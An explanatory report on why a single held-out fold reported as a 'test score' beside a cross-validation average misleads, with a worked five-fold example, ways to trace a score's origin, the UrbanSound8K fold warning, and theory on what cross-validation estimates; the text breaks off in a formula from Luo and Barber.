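# A single held-out fold reported as a test result beside a cross-validation average

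## Folds, averages and test sets

Cross-validation estimates, from a single dataset, how well a predictive model will do on new cases. The analyst divides the data into parts and trains the model several times, leaving out a different part each time and scoring the model on that part. Studies usually report the average of these scores. Many studies of small datasets also report a "test score" beside the average, and in some of them this score comes from one of the parts already included in the average.

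Datasets small enough to invite this practice are common. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) looked at the most-used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public machine learning repository, and found that more than half have fewer than 1,000 samples. Their examples include ACI-Bench, a medical language processing dataset with 207 samples. An analyst with so few samples will be reluctant to use any for testing instead of training.

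### Why the training cases cannot do the scoring

A labelled case is a case with a known right answer, such as a scan with its diagnosis or an email marked as spam or not spam. Training adjusts a model until its predictions agree as well as possible with the labels of the training cases. The result is a fitted model, which is one particular predictor. The training procedure is the entire process that turns a dataset into a fitted model, including any tuning.

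A model can match its training labels just by memorizing them, so matching them is a poor guide to how it will perform on new data. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, describes the extreme case of a model that only repeats its training labels. Such a model would score perfectly on those cases and predict nothing useful about any others. This failure is usually called overfitting.

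Neural networks can come close to that extreme. For *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), researchers replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with a random one and trained networks on the result without changing the training settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but those labels had no connection with the pictures, so the fit could not help with new ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) compares the outcomes with real and random labels. Training error is low in both cases, but test error is low with the real labels and high with the random ones, so training error alone does not show whether a network is useful.

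Most overfitting is milder than this. Any set of training cases contains chance patterns, and a model fits some of them along with the real pattern, which inflates its score on those cases. In 1986, the statistician Bradley Efron named the resulting gap between training and test error "optimism" (Lei, 2025, *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*).

### Training, validation and test data

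The simplest remedy is to set aside some of the data as a hold-out set. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, described a cautious statistician who sets aside a random part of the sample without looking at it, then "plays without inhibition on what is left". Larson had already split a sample at random in 1931, in a study of regression equations in education, to see how much their apparent accuracy shrank on new cases. In a scikit-learn example using the iris dataset, a classifier trained on 90 of the 150 flowers has an accuracy of 0.96 on the other 60.

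One hold-out set is enough as long as nobody makes a decision after seeing its score. But most training procedures have settings that somebody must choose, such as how heavily to penalise complicated models or how long to train. An analyst who tries twenty values and keeps the one that does best on the hold-out set has used that set to build the model. The usual answer is to divide the data three ways. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, set out the three roles:

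- Training data fix the model's internal parameters.
- Validation data guide choices: the type of model, its settings, when to stop training, the threshold above which an output counts as a yes.
- Test data score the chosen model once the choices are over.

A subset's role depends on how it is used. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with early stopping, which means watching a network's score on some subset and ending training when that score stops improving. A subset used this way is development data even if the paper calls it a test set. They also note that many projects end by pooling the training and validation data and training once more with the settled choices. This produces a new model, which must still be scored on untouched data.

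Even an untouched hold-out set can be closer to the training data than it looks. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* is blunt about this:

 the first rule in that 2025 paper is that the analyst must draw the test set independently of all the data that went into building the model. Suppose a dataset holds images of both eyes of each patient. A random split will put some patients' left eyes in training and their right eyes in the hold-out set. An independent test set, in the strict sense, shares no people, sources or recordings with the training data, and it plays no part in training, tuning or the choice of what to report.

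Dividing the data three ways leaves a small study with little data in each part. With 200 cases, a 60:20:20 split gives 120 for training and 40 each for validation and testing, and shuffling the cases differently would change the result. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives this dependence on the luck of the split as the reason for replacing a single 80:20 split with cross-validation.

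### k-fold cross-validation

In k-fold cross-validation every case takes a turn at being left out. The steps are these:

1. Shuffle the cases and divide them into k equal parts, the folds.
2. Leave out the first fold and run the whole training procedure on the other k − 1 folds, starting from scratch. Anything the procedure takes from data, such as the averages it uses to rescale the inputs, must come from those k − 1 folds.
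3. Use the fitted model to predict the cases in the left-out fold, compare the predictions with the labels, and record the score.
4. Repeat with the second fold left out, then the third, until every fold has had its turn.
5. Average the k scores.

The last step gives the cross-validation average. If fold j has n_j cases and its model predicts c_j of them correctly, the fold's score is s_j = c_j / n_j, and the average over the k folds is (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_k) / k. With equal folds, this equals the total number of correct predictions divided by the number of cases. With unequal folds, the two differ slightly, and Baygin and colleagues weight each fold by its share of the cases so that every case counts the same.

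Each case receives exactly one prediction, from a model that was not trained on it, and is also used to train the other k − 1 models. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) bases its whole analysis on this double role. The analyst ends up with k fitted models, and often trains one more on all the data for actual use.

Baygin and colleagues suggest starting with a k of 5 or 10 when the cases are independent. A larger k gives each model more training data, but it requires more training runs and leaves fewer cases in each fold.

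Classification studies often use stratified folds, which keep the proportions of the classes roughly equal from fold to fold. In an example from scikit-learn, a list has 45 cases of one class followed by 5 of the other. Cutting the list into three folds without shuffling puts all five rare cases in the last fold, so the model tested on that fold trains on none of them. Stratification puts two rare cases in each of two folds and one in the third.

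K-fold cross-validation grew out of leave-one-out cross-validation, which Mosteller and Tukey described in 1968. Leave-one-out trains on all the cases but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for every case in the dataset. With 200 cases, it takes 200 training runs on 199 cases each. Mosteller and Tukey wrote that this "squeezes the data almost dry". Stone made the idea into a general method for choosing predictors as well as assessing them. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) credits Geisser (1975) with the k-fold version, which he introduced as an alternative that needs less computation.

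Repeated random splitting, also known as Monte Carlo cross-validation, randomly divides the data into training and test parts many times and averages the scores. The analyst can make as many splits as computing time allows, but some cases will land in the test part several times and others may never do so.

The case for a separate test set still holds. The scikit-learn documentation advises holding one out for the final evaluation and running the folds only within the remaining data. But the software stores the score on each left-out fold as "test_score", so "test" in a results table can refer to either a left-out fold or the separate test set. Stone preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence".

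### Accuracy and AUC

The simplest score for a fold is accuracy, the share of cases that the model gets right. For yes-or-no questions, many studies report the AUC as well, or instead. It applies to models that output a number for each case, with higher numbers for cases more likely to be positive. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one. It is calculated as the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case has the higher number, with each tie counted as half a pair.

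Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negative cases score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, which makes nine positive-negative pairs. The positive case at 0.9 scores higher than all three negatives, the one at 0.6 scores higher than two, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than one and ties with another. Counting the tie as half, the total is 6.5, so the AUC is 6.5 / 9, or about 0.72. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

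AUC stands for "area under the curve", here the ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases that the model correctly flags against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for a positive prediction moves from high to low. The AUC therefore needs no threshold, and it does not depend on how common positive cases are. The second property is also a drawback, as Baygin and colleagues show with a constructed example. They give one classifier 100 positive and 100 negative cases, then the same 100 positives with 1,900 negatives whose outputs have the same distribution as those of the original negatives. The AUC is 0.934 both times, but at a fixed threshold the share of positive predictions that are correct falls from 94.4% to 47.2%.

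An analyst who computes the AUC inside each cross-validation fold and averages the results compares each positive case only with the negative cases in the same fold. With 100 positives and 100 negatives spread evenly over five folds, each fold has 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, so the five folds use 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs in the dataset. A fold without positive cases has no AUC, which is another reason to stratify.

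### A report with two scores

In an invented study, analysts divide 200 labelled cases into five folds of 40, so each model trains on 160 cases. They score the models by accuracy.

| Fold left out | Folds used for training | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 31 | 77.5% |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 34 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 33 | 82.5% |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 35 | 87.5% |
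| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 37 | 92.5% |

The models get 170 of the 200 cases right, for a cross-validation average of 85.0%. The published report gives "cross-validation accuracy 85.0%, test accuracy 92.5%", but its test accuracy is the result for fold 5. This is a single-fold score, the score of one model on the one fold left out of its training data. The 37 correct predictions that produce the 92.5% are also counted in the 85.0%.

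Readers of the report usually see the two percentages without a table. Before they rely on either, they need to ask which model it describes, because the study produced five fitted models and may have trained a sixth on all 200 cases. They also need to ask, for each score, whether the test cases were used to train any of the models, and whether those cases come from the same people or recordings as the training cases.

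A fold of 40 cases also gives an imprecise score. The 7.5-point difference between the two percentages amounts to three cases. It also matters whether the analysts used scores to choose the model's settings, when to stop training, the random seed (the number that fixes the shuffle and the model's starting state), or the fold itself. Fold 5 has the highest score of the five, and it is unclear from the report whether the analysts named it as the test fold before or after they knew that.

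## Finding out where a reported test score came from

A reported "test accuracy 92.5%" could come from at least five procedures. In the example, the score comes from a fold that is already in the average. The analysts could instead have set 40 cases aside before cross-validation, collected new cases for the test, used one fold both to tune the model and to test it, or looked at all five fold scores before choosing one to call the test. For each procedure, the table gives a fair name for the score and the case counts in a study where cross-validation and any hold-out set share 200 cases.

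| Where the test cases came from | Cases behind the average | Cases behind the test score | Name for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the five folds | 200 | 40 of the same 200 | Single-fold score |
| A part set aside before cross-validation | 160 | The other 40 | Hold-out score |
| A fold that also guided tuning or early stopping | 200 | 40 of the same 200 | Validation score |
| A fold picked after the analysts saw the fold scores | 200 | 40 of the same 200 | Selected fold score, with the rule for selecting it |
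| Data collected separately | 200 | Any number of new cases | Independent test score, if the new data share no people, sources or recordings with the old |

A fold that guided tuning can't be called a "test" fold under the roles that Baygin and colleagues set out. "Single-fold score" is a safer name for the result even if the fold guided nothing, because its 40 cases also helped train the other models.

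### Counting the cases

The quickest check is to compare the number of cases behind each score with the size of the dataset. In a study with 200 cases and a test score based on 40 of them, a cross-validation average that covers all 200 must include the test cases. If the average comes from five folds of 32 cases, it covers only 160, so the analysts probably set the other 40 aside first.

A reader needs the fold sizes as well as the test set size to tell whether a score came from a separate hold-out set or a single cross-validation fold, because a hold-out set is often a fifth of the data, the same size as one fold of five. *Predicting Diabetes Using Machine Learning* (2025) divides 520 cases into 416 for training and 104 for testing, and also describes k-fold cross-validation of the dataset. Five folds cut from all 520 cases would have 104 cases each, the same as the test set, while five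 folds cut from the 416 training cases would have 83 or 84.

Readers can also use counts to correct a paper's description of its test set. Correia, Santos and Ferreira (2026), in *Automatic Identification of Parallelizable Loops Using Transformer-Based Source Code Representations*, trained a classifier to recognise program loops that a computer can safely run in parallel. They used ten-fold cross-validation on 8,340 code samples. They describe the test set in each round as 20% of the data, which would be 1,668 samples. But their confusion matrices, which count the right and wrong predictions for each class, total only 834 samples for each fold shown, a tenth of the data. Each test set was therefore a single fold.

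When analysts do set test cases aside first, the order of steps should show it. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), like the scikit-learn documentation, recommends isolating the test set before cross-validation begins. In Python code that uses scikit-learn, this is usually a call to `train_test_split` above the loop over the folds, and only the training part enters the loop. If the loop receives the whole dataset and a later line loads fold 5 for a "final test", the test cases also contributed to the cross-validation average. A stated seed helps with this check. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) gives the seed (42) for its five stratified folds, so anyone with the data and the code could rebuild them. In a study that also reported a test score, rebuilding the folds would show whether the test cases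 match one of them.

Even when a paper reports a score on a separate set, its cross-validation score can be too high. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) is about activation probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes while processing a text. For each of five language models, the researchers searched over layers, four ways of pooling the activations and three regularization settings. They kept the configuration with the highest five-fold AUC and then scored it on a separate split of 152 samples. The results table has one column for each AUC. The cross-validation column is shifted upward because it was used to choose the configuration, while the 152-sample column is a hold-out score.

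### Folds that guided the training

To find out whether a fold also guided tuning or early stopping, a reader has to look at how those decisions were made, because case counts don't show this. In code, one sign is the same fold number in both the validation and test settings, and another is a line that saves the model whenever its test score improves. In a paper, phrases such as "best epoch" or "highest accuracy reached" are a reason to check which cases were used to choose the best result.

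Analysts can avoid the problem and still use cross-validation. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does this for a classifier that judges steps in mathematical solutions written by language models. For each test fold, the researchers use the next fold for validation and the remaining three for training. They choose the network settings and the saved version of the model on the validation fold, and use the test fold only for scoring. With 200 cases, this would leave 120 for training instead of 160. Very small datasets are also hard to split this way. One of the paper's datasets has 41 solutions, of which only four are fully correct, so some folds may contain no fully correct ones. The researchers pool the test counts from all folds before computing their main score, but warn that small validation sets can still make the choice of model unstable.

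*EFGPP* (2026), a study that predicts migraine from genetic data, uses a similar three-way division within each of five folds. It calls the design a "stratified five-fold held-out validation framework" and says it is not strict nested cross-validation, in which analysts repeat all tuning in a further set of folds inside each training portion. Readers can tell from this description that the test cases took no part in the search and that all five scores come from one dataset.

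### Folds chosen after scoring

The loop classifier has an average test accuracy of 99.60% over ten folds. Correia and colleagues also examine a few folds individually, with confusion matrices that give accuracies of 99.64% for fold 7, 99.88% for fold 8 and 99.04% for fold 2. They state how they picked each one. They picked fold 7 because it had the lowest validation loss, so the choice did not depend on its test samples. They picked fold 8 because it had no false positives among its 834 test samples, the same samples used to calculate its 99.88% accuracy. Fold 8 had the highest validation loss of the ten.

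Correia and colleagues lead with the average and label the other results as best and worst cases, so their paper is clear enough. But if somebody copied 99.88% into a comparison table as the paper's test accuracy, without the rule used to select it, readers could not allow for the selection.

Words such as "best fold", "representative fold" or "best model" usually indicate that the fold was chosen after scoring. So does a fold number with no obvious reason behind it, such as fold 4 of 5. The first or last fold may also have been chosen for its score, since one of them will sometimes have the highest. The strongest evidence that the fold was chosen in advance is a dated plan or an early version of the code that names it before any results exist.

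Authors can also report the order in which they made their choices. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a probe on 200 generated texts with five stratified folds, the same size as the example. The researchers chose layer 16 of the language model as a default before comparing layers. Layer 20 did better in the comparison, but they kept the layer 16 results and said that these probably understate the best AUC slightly. They were less strict about AUCs below 0.5, which they replaced with one minus the value. They therefore chose the direction of the prediction after seeing the score, so a probe with no real signal would average somewhat above 0.5.

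Analysts can also read too much into a high fold score. In *Simultaneous Estimation of Manipulation Skill and Hand Grasp Force* (2025), a neural network classifies hand movements from ultrasound images of the forearm. Its mean test accuracy ranges from 89.0% on fold 2 to 98.9% on fold 4, and the five folds average 94.9%. The paper takes the higher folds as evidence of better generalization, but easier test images or luck would produce the same pattern, so the result gives no reason to prefer the model from fold 4.

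### Separately collected data

If test data were collected separately, a paper should be able to name another source, place or period for them, and the test cases should not be included in the original total. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes to detect deception on simple true-or-false material and evaluates them on ten other datasets of language model responses, none of which supplied training data. However, the researchers chose the single best probe using 50 samples held out from each of three of these datasets. If they score that probe on the remaining samples from those three, the test cases are new but come from sources already used to choose it. The other seven datasets played no part in that choice, so an accurate report would give their results separately.

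### Why a fold tends to agree with its own average

If the test score comes from one of the folds in the cross-validation average, some of the agreement between the two percentages arises because the average includes that score. A close match is therefore not independent confirmation of either result.

Let each fold score have standard deviation σ, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. Let A be the average of the k fold scores s_1 to s_k. The covariance of s_1 with A has one term for s_1 with itself, σ², and k − 1 terms for s_1 with the other folds, rσ² each, all divided by k:

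cov(s_1, A) = σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Every fold has this same covariance with A. Since A is the average of the folds, its variance is also σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

corr(s_1, A) = √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

If the fold scores are uncorrelated (r = 0), the correlation between one fold's score and the average is √(1/5), or about 0.45, with five folds and 0.32 with ten. Studies with a high five-fold average would therefore still tend to have a high score on fold 5, because that fold makes up a fifth of the average. A replication would need cases that were not used in the cross-validation.

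Any positive correlation between folds strengthens the effect. Eve and colleagues give an approximation by Nadeau and Bengio for repeated random splits, in which r is about equal to the share of the data used for testing. For a share of one-fifth, r is about 0.2 and the formula gives 0.60. Folds do not overlap, whereas random splits can, so the approximation is only a rough guide to r for folds.

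We can use the same reasoning to judge how surprising the gap in the example is. The variance of s_5 − A is σ² minus the variance of A, or σ²(1 − r)(k − 1) / k. For 40 independent cases and an accuracy of 85%, σ is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 40), or about 5.6 percentage points. With r = 0, the gap between one fold and the average has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the observed gap of 7.5 points is about 1.5 standard deviations.

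Comparing fold 5 with only the other four folds again gives a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. The models for those four folds got 133 of 160 cases right, or 83.1%, so the gap grows to 9.4 points, but its standard deviation also grows, to σ√(1 + 1/4), or about 6.3 points. The two comparisons always give the same result because the gap to the full average is four-fifths of the gap to the other folds, and its standard deviation is smaller by the same factor.

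If the analysts chose the fold in advance, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in seven. If they picked the highest-scoring fold, they should expect a gap close to this size, because the best of five such scores is on average about 6.6 points above their mean.

### UrbanSound8K

The best-documented warning against single-fold scores comes from *UrbanSound8K* (2014), a dataset by Salamon, Jacoby and Bello that is much larger than the one in the example. It contains 8,732 sound clips of up to four seconds in ten classes, such as car horns, drilling and street music. The clips come from field recordings on the website Freesound, and the creators sorted them into ten fixed folds so that research groups could compare results.

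After the release, the dataset's creators noticed two recurring mistakes and added a warning about them. The warning appears in a copy of the dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. Some researchers reshuffled the clips, which puts related ones in both training and test data. Others trained on folds 1 to 9, tested on fold 10 and reported only that accuracy. The creators wrote "Don't evaluate just on one split!" and asked for the average over all ten folds, because models tend to score much higher on fold 10 than, for example, on fold 1.

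The last fold is a natural default, and a researcher who chooses it before seeing any scores still gets a flattering result. The advantage carries over from one study to the next because the folds are fixed.

Published results show how far a single fold can be from the average. *Learning spectro-temporal representations of complex sounds with parameterized neural networks* (2021) gives the mean, lowest and highest accuracy over the ten folds for three networks:

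| Network | Mean | Lowest fold | Highest fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-CNN, from 2017 | 79% | 71% | 85% |
| CNN10 | 84% | 76% | 93% |
| CNN10 with learnable sound filters | 82% | 74% | 90% |

The weakest network's score on its best fold, 85%, is higher than the strongest network's average. A paper that reported only that score could claim to improve on a better model.

Arnault, Hanssens and Riche (2020), in *Urban Sound Classification*, compared five networks on the same folds and found standard deviations of 3.9 to 5.2 points between fold scores. If the roughly 870 clips in a fold were independent, sampling noise at these accuracies would be only about 1.2 to 1.4 points, so most of the spread must have another cause. Clips from the same recording may tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together, and some folds may be harder, as the dataset's creators reported.

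According to a note under the results table, each of these scores is the highest that the network reached on that fold during training. Each fold was therefore used to choose the stopping point for its own score, so all ten are validation scores and their average is too high by an unknown amount. The 2021 study used code from Arnault and colleagues to train and evaluate both CNN10 versions, so its figures for them may have the same problem.

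Similar clues turn up in other work on the dataset:

- GitHub's *UrbanSound8k multi-class audio classification*, a recipe for the speech software SpeechBrain, gives ten commands for cross-validation. Each one names the same fold as validation and test data, so any decision based on the validation score also affects the test score. The recipe also shows a single-fold accuracy of 75.5% and warns that such a result is insufficient for publication. Its confusion matrix adds up to 837 clips. The dataset's metadata file lists the fold of every clip, so a reader can check which fold has that many.
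- *Seeing Sound* (2022) reports an accuracy of 76% on 874 clips. That is a tenth of the dataset, rounded up, and so a single test set and not an average over all the clips.
- *Mixer is more than just a model* (2024) presents both the average and the best result from ten-fold cross-validation. The label "best" tells readers which of the two to leave out of comparisons.
- *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) shuffles the clips and takes a random 20% for testing, with seed 42. The description is complete enough for a reader to recognise the reshuffling that the creators warned against.

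### Surveys of reporting practice

Surveys of published studies suggest that single splits are common, at least in medicine. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 220 systematic reviews of machine learning in healthcare, covering 10,963 studies. Fewer than 14% of the studies were recorded as using cross-validation, though some reviews may have omitted this detail. They also cite a review of 62 studies on chest imaging for COVID-19, which found that most had a high risk of bias and listed validation on a single hold-out set as one of three main causes.

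Validation practices differ between fields. *Learning Software Bug Reports* (2025) found that k-fold cross-validation was the preferred method in its field, but noted that repeated retraining makes it less practical for large neural networks. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (2024), 14.9% of the reviewed studies used cross-validation without a separate split, and about 17% did not divide their data properly.

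Categories like these do not show how often a "test" score is one of the folds in the cross-validation average. A survey would probably count such a paper as using cross-validation or as having a test set, and either would look like acceptable practice.

*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed of the surveys, also shows how hard it can be to trace a score. Two reviewers read each paper in a random sample of 101 published from 2019 to 2023. They found that 66 papers tested their models on data outside the training set and 24 did not. They could not tell for 7 papers, and the question did not apply to the other 4. Only 32 of the 83 papers with repeated results gave any measure of spread, so readers of the other 51 could not have seen whether one fold stood out. Only 19 of the 101 papers linked to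 their code. For the other 82, a reader has to rely on the case counts and the written method, or ask the authors for the fold scores.

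## What each score estimates

A reader who knows which test cases produced a score must still work out which model it describes. Each of the five fold models in the example has its own accuracy on new cases, as does any sixth model trained on all the data. The training procedure also has an average accuracy, which it would reach over many such studies. The 85.0% and the 92.5% estimate different accuracies among these, and neither comes from testing the sixth model.

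### Four quantities

Most theoretical work uses error rates instead of accuracies, so the two scores become 15.0% and 7.5%. Let R(f) be the true error rate of a fitted model f, which is the share of its predictions that would be wrong on an endless supply of new cases from the same population. Let f_j be the model trained without fold j, and f_all the model trained on all the data.

| Quantity | Notation | Score that estimates it |
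|---|---|---|
| Error of the one model scored on fold 5 | R(f_5) | Single-fold score, 7.5% |
| Average error of the five models fitted in this run | R̄ = (R(f_1) + … + R(f_5)) / 5 | Cross-validation average, 15.0% |
| Expected error of the training procedure with 160 training cases | μ_160, the mean of R(f) over all possible training sets of 160 | Cross-validation average, 15.0% |
| Error of the final model refitted on all 200 cases | R(f_all) | None directly; the cross-validation average is the usual substitute |

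R(f_5), R̄ and R(f_all) all depend on which 200 cases the analysts collected, whereas μ_160 depends only on the training procedure, the population and the training size. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) likewise treats the error for one training set as a random variable and its average as a constant. All four quantities would be equal for a procedure that returned the same model whatever data it received, an extreme case that Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) use as a baseline in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*. The more a fitted model depends on its particular training cases, the further apart the quantities can be.

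The single-fold score estimates R(f_5) because f_5 did not learn from fold 5. Each of the fold's 40 cases is a fresh draw on which the model errs with probability R(f_5), so the score equals R(f_5) on average, provided that the analysts chose the fold in advance. The same reasoning applies to all five folds, so the cross-validation average equals R̄ on average. Every model in the run learned from 160 randomly chosen cases, so both scores have the expected value μ_160. The 7.5% is therefore also an estimate of μ_160, but a noisier one than the 15.0%.

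R̄ is a slightly odd quantity because averaging the error rates of five models is not a way of using them to make predictions. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (2026) interprets the average error of two models as the error of a predictor that picks one of them at random. Combining the five models by vote would create a different predictor, whose error rate neither score estimates.

Lei describes the route from the cross-validation average to the refitted model as a chain of approximations. In the example it has four links:

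1. From the observed 15.0% to R̄. The gap depends on which cases each model happened to face.
2. From R̄ to μ_160. These five training sets may have produced better or worse models than usual.
3. From μ_160 to μ_200, the expected error with 200 training cases. The gap comes from the larger training set.
4. From μ_200 to R(f_all). The full dataset, too, may have produced a better or worse model than usual.

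### What deployers and researchers need

A hospital that plans to use a model needs to know the error of the model it will install. This is R(f_all) if the analysts refit on all the data, or R(f_5) if they keep the model they tested on fold 5. A researcher who recommends a method needs to know the expected error, because readers will train the method on their own data.

Luo and Barber (2024) note in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that papers often treat how well a method performs and how well one fitted model performs as the same question. A paper might state that "Logistic regression performs well on this problem", which is a claim about a method, but support it with the hold-out score of a single fitted model.

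Chang, Hilsenbeck and Fuqua (2005), in *Genomic approaches in the management and treatment of breast cancer*, describe a 92-gene predictor of response to the drug docetaxel, which Chang's team had built from gene activity in the tumours of 24 patients. In cross-validation, the predictions were right for 21 of the 24 patients, or 88%. The paper explains that in leave-one-out cross-validation, a slightly different classifier predicts each left-out case, so the error rate describes the process of building classifiers rather than any specific classifier. The team also tested its classifier on six later patients, which evaluates that one classifier directly, but on a very small sample.

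### Why cross-validation says little about the refitted model

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, proved that for ordinary linear regression the cross-validation average does not follow R(f_all) from dataset to dataset. If the 200 cases happened to produce an unusually good final model by this method, the average need not be unusually good too.

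They write X for the features of the training cases and Y for the labels. Err_XY is the expected loss on a new case of the model fitted to this particular X and Y, and Err is the mean of Err_XY over all training sets of the same size:

Err_XY = E[loss on a new case | X, Y], Err = E[Err_XY]

In the notation above, Err_XY is R(f_all) and Err is μ_200, except that the loss is now the squared difference between prediction and label. The theorem assumes that each label is a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise, y_i = x_i·θ + ε_i, with the same noise variance for every case, and that the analyst estimates the coefficients θ by least squares. Under these assumptions, the cross-validation estimate is independent of Err_XY given the features.

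The proof has three steps:

1. The true error Err_XY depends on the training data only through the fitted coefficients, θ̂. Once these are known, so is the model's expected loss on new cases.
2. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, y_i − x_i·θ̂, which are the errors of the full-data model on its own training cases. To see this, add x_i·κ to every label, where κ is any fixed vector. The coefficients fitted without any given fold shift by κ, so the prediction for a left-out case shifts by x_i·κ, exactly as much as its label. The cross-validation errors stay the same. Setting κ = −θ̂ turns the labels into the residuals, so the residuals are enough to compute the estimate.
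3. In least squares with Gaussian noise, the residuals are independent of θ̂, given the features. The coefficients absorb the part of the noise that a linear function of the features can fit, and the residuals contain the rest. For Gaussian noise of constant variance, these two parts are independent.

Bates and colleagues restate the result using a hypothetical second set of labels for the same features. Cross-validation on this second dataset would estimate the error of the model trained on the original data just as well as cross-validation on the original data does.

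The theorem holds the features fixed, so it compares Err_XY with an intermediate quantity, Err_X, the average of Err_XY over all possible labels for those features. The expected squared error of the cross-validation estimate splits into two parts:

E[(estimate − Err_XY)²] = E[(estimate − Err_X)²] + E[var(Err_XY | X)]

The last term is never negative, so cross-validation estimates Err_X at least as accurately as it estimates Err_XY, the error of the model at hand. Bates and colleagues then relate Err_X to Err by letting the number of features p grow in proportion to the number of cases n. The variance of Err_XY due to the labels then shrinks like 1/n, while the variance of Err_X shrinks like 1/n². Err_X is therefore very close to Err, and cross-validation estimates both more accurately than it estimates Err_XY.

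They checked this in a simulation with n = 100 cases, p = 20 independent Gaussian features and ten folds, drawing 2,000 datasets for each set of features. The cross-validation estimate had a smaller mean squared error for Err_X than for Err_XY, and the usual confidence intervals contained Err_X more often. In the same setting, the estimate's correlation with Err_XY was below 1%, and it was weakly correlated (8.5%) with R̄, the average error of the fold models.

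Some datasets produced clearly better models than others, but the near-zero correlation means that cross-validation could not identify which ones. With a noise variance of 1, the paper's formulas give an Err of about 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.09 for Err_XY. The features account for only about 0.01 of this spread, and the rest comes from the labels.

The theorem covers only least squares under a correct linear model, so it does not apply directly to a classifier scored by accuracy. For logistic regression, the paper has simulations but no proof. In these, the correlation with Err_XY was again small, though larger than for least squares, and cross-validation was slightly more accurate for Err than for Err_XY. With ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, the correlation rose to as much as 15%.

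The distinction also matters little in practice when n is large relative to p. If p stays fixed while n grows, the correlation still tends to zero, but the gap between Err_XY and Err becomes negligible compared with the sampling noise in the estimate. An analyst with 10,000 cases and five features can use either target, but one with 200 cases and 50 features should distinguish between them.

### Hold-out scores and refitting

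A single hold-out set leads to the same problem if the analysts refit afterwards. If they train on 160 cases, score the model on the other 40, and then retrain on all 200, the hold-out score is an unbiased estimate for the 160-case model, with a valid standard error. For least squares, the independence theorem applies to this score as an estimate for the refitted model, as it does to cross-validation. The theorem also covers the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, and Mallows's C_p, a formula that adjusts the training error.

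The standard error from the 40 cases is too small for this second use because it reflects only the choice of test cases. It leaves out the variation among models trained on different sets of 160 cases, the variation in the refitted model, and the effect of training on fewer cases.

Bates and colleagues consider the shortfall too small to be a major concern in practice, but one result in their tables is less reassuring. They trained a logistic regression on 80 of 100 cases, tested it on the other 20 and then refitted it. The resulting 90% intervals missed the refitted model's error 20% of the time, and the interval was too high in four out of five of these misses.

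### Testing a model and testing an algorithm

Luo and Barber separate two questions, EvaluateModel and EvaluateAlg. EvaluateModel concerns R(f), the error of one fitted model. EvaluateAlg concerns μ_n, the expected error of the algorithm when it trains on n cases. Their "algorithm" is what this report calls a training procedure.

A hold-out set is enough to answer EvaluateModel. Once training is over, the model is a fixed rule that has the same probability of error on each new case, independently of the others, so it doesn't matter how the analysts produced it. In the example, f_5 got 37 of 40 cases right. If the analysts named fold 5 in advance, this result shows that f_5 is better than guessing, because a model no better than a coin toss would do this well about once in 100 million tries.

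Without further assumptions, the same data cannot settle whether the training procedure is better than guessing. Luo and Barber consider any test that treats the algorithm as a black box. The test may run the algorithm any number of times on real, resampled or simulated data, but it cannot use knowledge of how the algorithm works. They require that, for every algorithm and population, the test certifies a high-error algorithm with probability at most α. They ask how often such a test can certify a good algorithm.

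A good algorithm and a flawed copy of it can show why the answer is "rarely". The copy behaves exactly like the original unless its training data include a certain rare type of case, and then it returns a model that is always wrong. Suppose a set of 160 training cases has a 50% chance of including this type. If the good algorithm never errs, the copy has an expected error of about 50%, no better than guessing, so a valid test with α = 5% may certify it at most 5% of the time.

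But a dataset of 200 cases has a 42% chance of containing no such case, since 0.5^(200/160) = 0.42. On those datasets the test cannot distinguish the algorithms. Simulated data do not help, because there are infinitely many possible cases to try. So 0.42 times the good algorithm's chance of passing can be at most 5%, which limits that chance to about 12%.

The theorem of Luo and Barber makes this precise for losses with an upper limit, such as classification errors. Let N be the number of available cases, τ the error threshold and R_max the largest error that any model could have. Apart from a small correction to τ, the probability of certifying a good algorithm is at most

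α × ((R_max − μ_n) / (R_max − τ))^(N/n)

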